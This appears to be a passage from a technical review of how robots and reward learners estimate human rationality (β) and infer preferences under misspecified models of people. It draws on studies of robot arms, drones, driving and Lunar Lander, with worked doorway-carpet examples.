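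Fixing the length of the weight vector at 1 sets the scale, so in the doorway example the carpet weight is −1 and β is 1.1. If the designer adds the feature "wet wheels on carpet", the best fit puts all the weight on it, and β rises without limit.

A robot that infers a low β can ask for clarification, ignore the input, or keep planning with its posterior, which will barely differ from the prior because β is low.

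In the first test, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model included three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. It covered 19 sets of weights and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100.

| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High β and the right weights from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
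| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low β and no clear weights |
| The same, with the person in a different position | No | High β for avoiding the laptop from some demonstrations |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from one demonstration, the right weights from all 12 |

In the third test, the method missed a problem because some paths that kept away from the person also kept away from the laptop, so the robot confidently inferred the wrong goal. In the fourth, it raised a false alarm. The best path under the table feature lowers the cup to the table at once, but most people lowered it gradually, so their demonstrations looked careless.

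Carelessness can also lower β a great deal when the features are complete. In the laptop test, the most probable β was 100 with a single good demonstration but about 1 with all 12, because two people had come too close to the laptop.

Bobu and colleagues also let people correct the robot by pushing it. To estimate β quickly, the robot compares the push $u$ with $u^*$, the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount:

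$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ sets how much the person minds effort. A mostly sideways push that happens to lower the cup gets a low estimate, because pushing straight down would have taken less effort. The robot learned which estimates to trust from earlier pushes by 12 other people, and the researchers knew which feature each of them was trying to correct.

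In a user study with another 12 people, the robot either carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β kept its paths significantly closer to the desired ones than a fixed β did (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, there was no significant difference. Participants also reported less unintended learning but did not rate the robot significantly better at understanding or completing the task, as one would expect from a method that stops bad updates without finding the missing feature.

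Bobu and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. Checking when the apparent mistakes occur would help. In the doorway example, β is infinite if we fit only the choices made on wet days and 0 if we fit only those made on dry days, whereas an owner who was equally careless on both would give about 1.1 for each. But an owner who dislikes carpet in all weathers and pays no attention on dry days would make the same choices as the original owner. The robot should avoid carpet on dry days for this second owner, while the original owner doesn't care.

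### Updating β while the robot is running

A robot that only has to keep out of someone's way does not need to know why its predictions are failing. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, therefore treat β as a measure of confidence in the model, not of the person's rationality. Their small drone assumes that a person is walking towards a known goal by the shortest route. It repeats four steps:

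1. Observe the person's latest movement.
2. Update the probabilities of about ten values of β with the Boltzmann model.
3. Predict where the person may go, averaging over those values.
4. Plan a path with an estimated collision risk below 1%.

Between observations, the probabilities drift back towards equality, so older movements count for less.

The doorway example shows how quickly such predictions can change. Suppose the carpet weight is −1 and the learner ignores the drift, starting with equal probabilities for β values of 0.1, 1 and 10. It first predicts that the owner will avoid carpet 75% of the time. After five avoidances on a wet day, the prediction rises to 94%. A single crossing on a dry day then lowers it to 68%, because that crossing would be almost impossible if β were 10. In the building where the wheels are always wet, the predictions would soon be right, but the learner would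 attribute the avoidance to a more careful owner and would be wrong again on the next dry day.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated drone, comparing the updated β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a goal in the drone's model, all three versions did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that the model left out, the drone with the updated β generally kept further away from them and reached its own goal sooner. When people headed for a goal that the model left out, the drone with the updated β reached its own goal several seconds sooner and kept a similar distance from them.

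The two fixed values of β were deliberately extreme, so the experiment does not show that updating β beats a well-chosen constant. The people could not react to the drone because their movements were recorded. The estimated collision risk is also somewhat too low, because it uses the riskiest moment of a path rather than the risk of the whole path, though the drone keeps replanning as the person moves.

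Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, make the same case for moving agents in general, since any of them can move in a way the model did not predict. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applies the idea to driving. In one scene, a car travelling at 21 metres per second has right of way when a second car runs a stop sign. A neural network predicts that the second car will stay put because the cars around it do. With an updated confidence, the first car detects the danger 47.8 metres before the stop line, about 2.3 seconds away at that speed. Without the update, it detects the danger at 5.83 metres and crashes despite braking as hard as it can. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) continues this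 line of work.

In all these cases, it makes sense to widen the predictions whether the person is careless or the model lacks a feature. But a learner meant to infer what the owner values has to distinguish between these two causes.

### When a wrong reward predicts well

In February 2017, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans warned that a learner can infer a person's values incorrectly if it is wrong about the person's actions, information or plans. In one example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, and the learner tries to infer how much she values finishing.

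A learner that assumes Alice plans optimally apart from random noise predicts that she will work on the first day or not at all. After she puts the task off for six days, the learner assigns a very high probability to her not caring about it. When she finishes on day nine, its estimate returns almost to where it started, because it now attributes the whole sequence to noise. The learner therefore mistakes her procrastination first for a weak preference and then for a low β. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting, which gives extra weight to immediate costs and rewards, never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

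Predictive accuracy may not expose such errors. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A learner that models the person as enjoying the task predicts 99% of the days correctly. A learner that models the goal could reach 100%, but a few small errors about the plan would make it less accurate than the first. If a shortcut to the goal then appeared, the first learner would predict that the person would continue the task. The better predictor could therefore have inferred the worse reward, as in Shah and colleagues' experiment.

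### Which errors about the expert are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask when a learner with the wrong model of the expert still finds an acceptable reward, given unlimited data. Let $f$ be the assumed rule that turns a reward into behaviour, and $g$ the expert's real rule. If $f$ would lead to an acceptable reward when it was correct, it also does so for an expert who follows $g$ exactly when

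$$g(R) = f(t(R))$$

for some harmless change $t$ to the reward. In other words, the real expert must behave as the assumed expert would under a harmlessly altered reward.

They use two definitions of "harmless". The strict one requires the new reward to rank all policies in the same order as the original. They prove that this allows only potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between possible next states without changing the average. The looser one requires only that the new reward make the same policies optimal.

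If a learner assumes a Boltzmann expert with a fixed β, a wrong value of β only rescales the reward, so the error is harmless even under the strict definition. A wrong β did do damage in experiments by Brown and Niekum and by Ghosal and colleagues, but this is compatible with the result because their learners had limited data and the rewards had a fixed scale.

If the expert's β varies from state to state but stays positive, the best action in each state is still the most likely. The learned reward then has the right optimal policy, but it can give the wrong weight to each choice and rank other policies wrongly. Both definitions apply to a single environment, so this error can still lead to the wrong route in another environment, as with the owner who hurries in the rain.

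A wrong discount factor can fail both tests. Suppose the owner chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after two steps, with a discount factor of 0.5 per step. The later reward is worth only 0.5 to the owner, who therefore usually takes the first. At a discount factor of 0.9 the later reward would be worth 1.62, but a robot that assumes this factor infers from the owner's choices a different reward, under which the first option is better. If the owner's impatience is a mistake, the robot will repeat it by choosing the first option too.

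The framework also requires the expert's behaviour to be possible under the assumed model. It therefore does not apply to the doorway example with a linear reward, because no carpet penalty predicts 100% avoidance with wet wheels and 50% with dry ones.

Models of people will always be slightly wrong, so it also matters how fast the error in the inferred reward grows with the error in the model. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The paper measures the error in the model by the KL divergence between the person's real choices and the predicted ones, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true weights $\theta^*$ and the inferred weights $\tilde\theta$.

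The discouraging result applies to continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any set of demonstrations, there is a possible expert whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The proof changes the expert's probabilities only at the exact actions demonstrated. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because a real person probably wouldn't favour one precise angle while avoiding nearly identical ones.

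Under a further assumption, the average error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model:

$$E\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, E\big[D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the person's policy, $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed one, and $c$ measures how sharply the probability of an action responds to the weights. Roughly, the assumption is that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where the assumption fails.

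The bound is weaker for experts who choose the better option more reliably. For a Boltzmann choice between two options with a single weight and β = 1, $c$ is at most $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability of choosing the better option. The factor $2/c$ is therefore at least about 11 when $q$ is 75%, and at least about 200 when $q$ is 99%. The bound for short-sighted people can also be very loose. With four actions, rewards up to 1, and discount factors of 0.8 for the person and 0.9 for the model, it allows a divergence of up to 40. A model that gives every action a probability of at least 1% would have a divergence of at most 4.6.

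The experiments were more reassuring than these numbers. In grid worlds and Lunar Lander, the reward error stayed small when the simulated person was only slightly biased. Hong and colleagues then collected landings from ten people and trained a network to imitate them. The people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position of the landing pad fell as the researchers shifted the assumed model from a near-optimal pilot towards this network.

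This test moved the model directly towards the right answer, and the unknown reward was a single number. Both theorems also assume that the demonstrations identify the reward and that the learner uses the right form for it. Hong and colleagues chose not to bound the loss in a new environment, because some environments greatly amplify small errors in the reward.

Larger errors in the model can do considerable damage. In *Human irrationality*, wrongly assuming a Boltzmann expert with β = 10 harmed the inferred reward far more than the differences between the biases did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because a distant one is beyond the range they consider. The learner infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. Because this person behaves consistently, the problem would not show up as a low β.

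### When a flexible reward absorbs mistakes

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the owner really is careless, dislikes carpet in all weathers and avoids it with 75% probability. The owner passes eight doorways, avoiding the carpet at six and crossing it at two. A learner with one carpet penalty again finds $\beta p = \ln 3$, which is now correct.

A more flexible learner gives the carpet at each doorway its own reward. It can treat every choice as deliberate by concluding that the owner likes the carpet at those two doorways. It then counts no choice as a mistake, so the fit keeps improving as β rises. The robot then crosses both carpets every time, and in a building where all the doorways resemble those two, it would never avoid carpet. A cautious planner would not help, because the high β makes the false preferences look certain.

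A second trip past the same doorways would probably expose the error. The flexible learner would predict 62.5% of the new choices correctly on average, compared with 75% for a learner that always predicts avoidance. But if the owner crossed at those two doorways because the edge of the carpet is hard to see there, the owner would make the same mistakes again, which would seem to confirm the preference.

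Researchers have measured parts of this risk. In one of Levine and colleagues' tests, FIRL absorbed the expert's mistakes in this way, but FIRL has no β to estimate. Choi and Kim estimated a high β, but their experts were perfect, so there were no mistakes to absorb. Bobu and colleagues warn that an expressive set of rewards may always contain one that explains the input, and that only more varied data can rule it out, but their own experiments used only a few features. None of these experiments made the reward progressively more flexible while tracking both the fitted β and the loss in a new environment.
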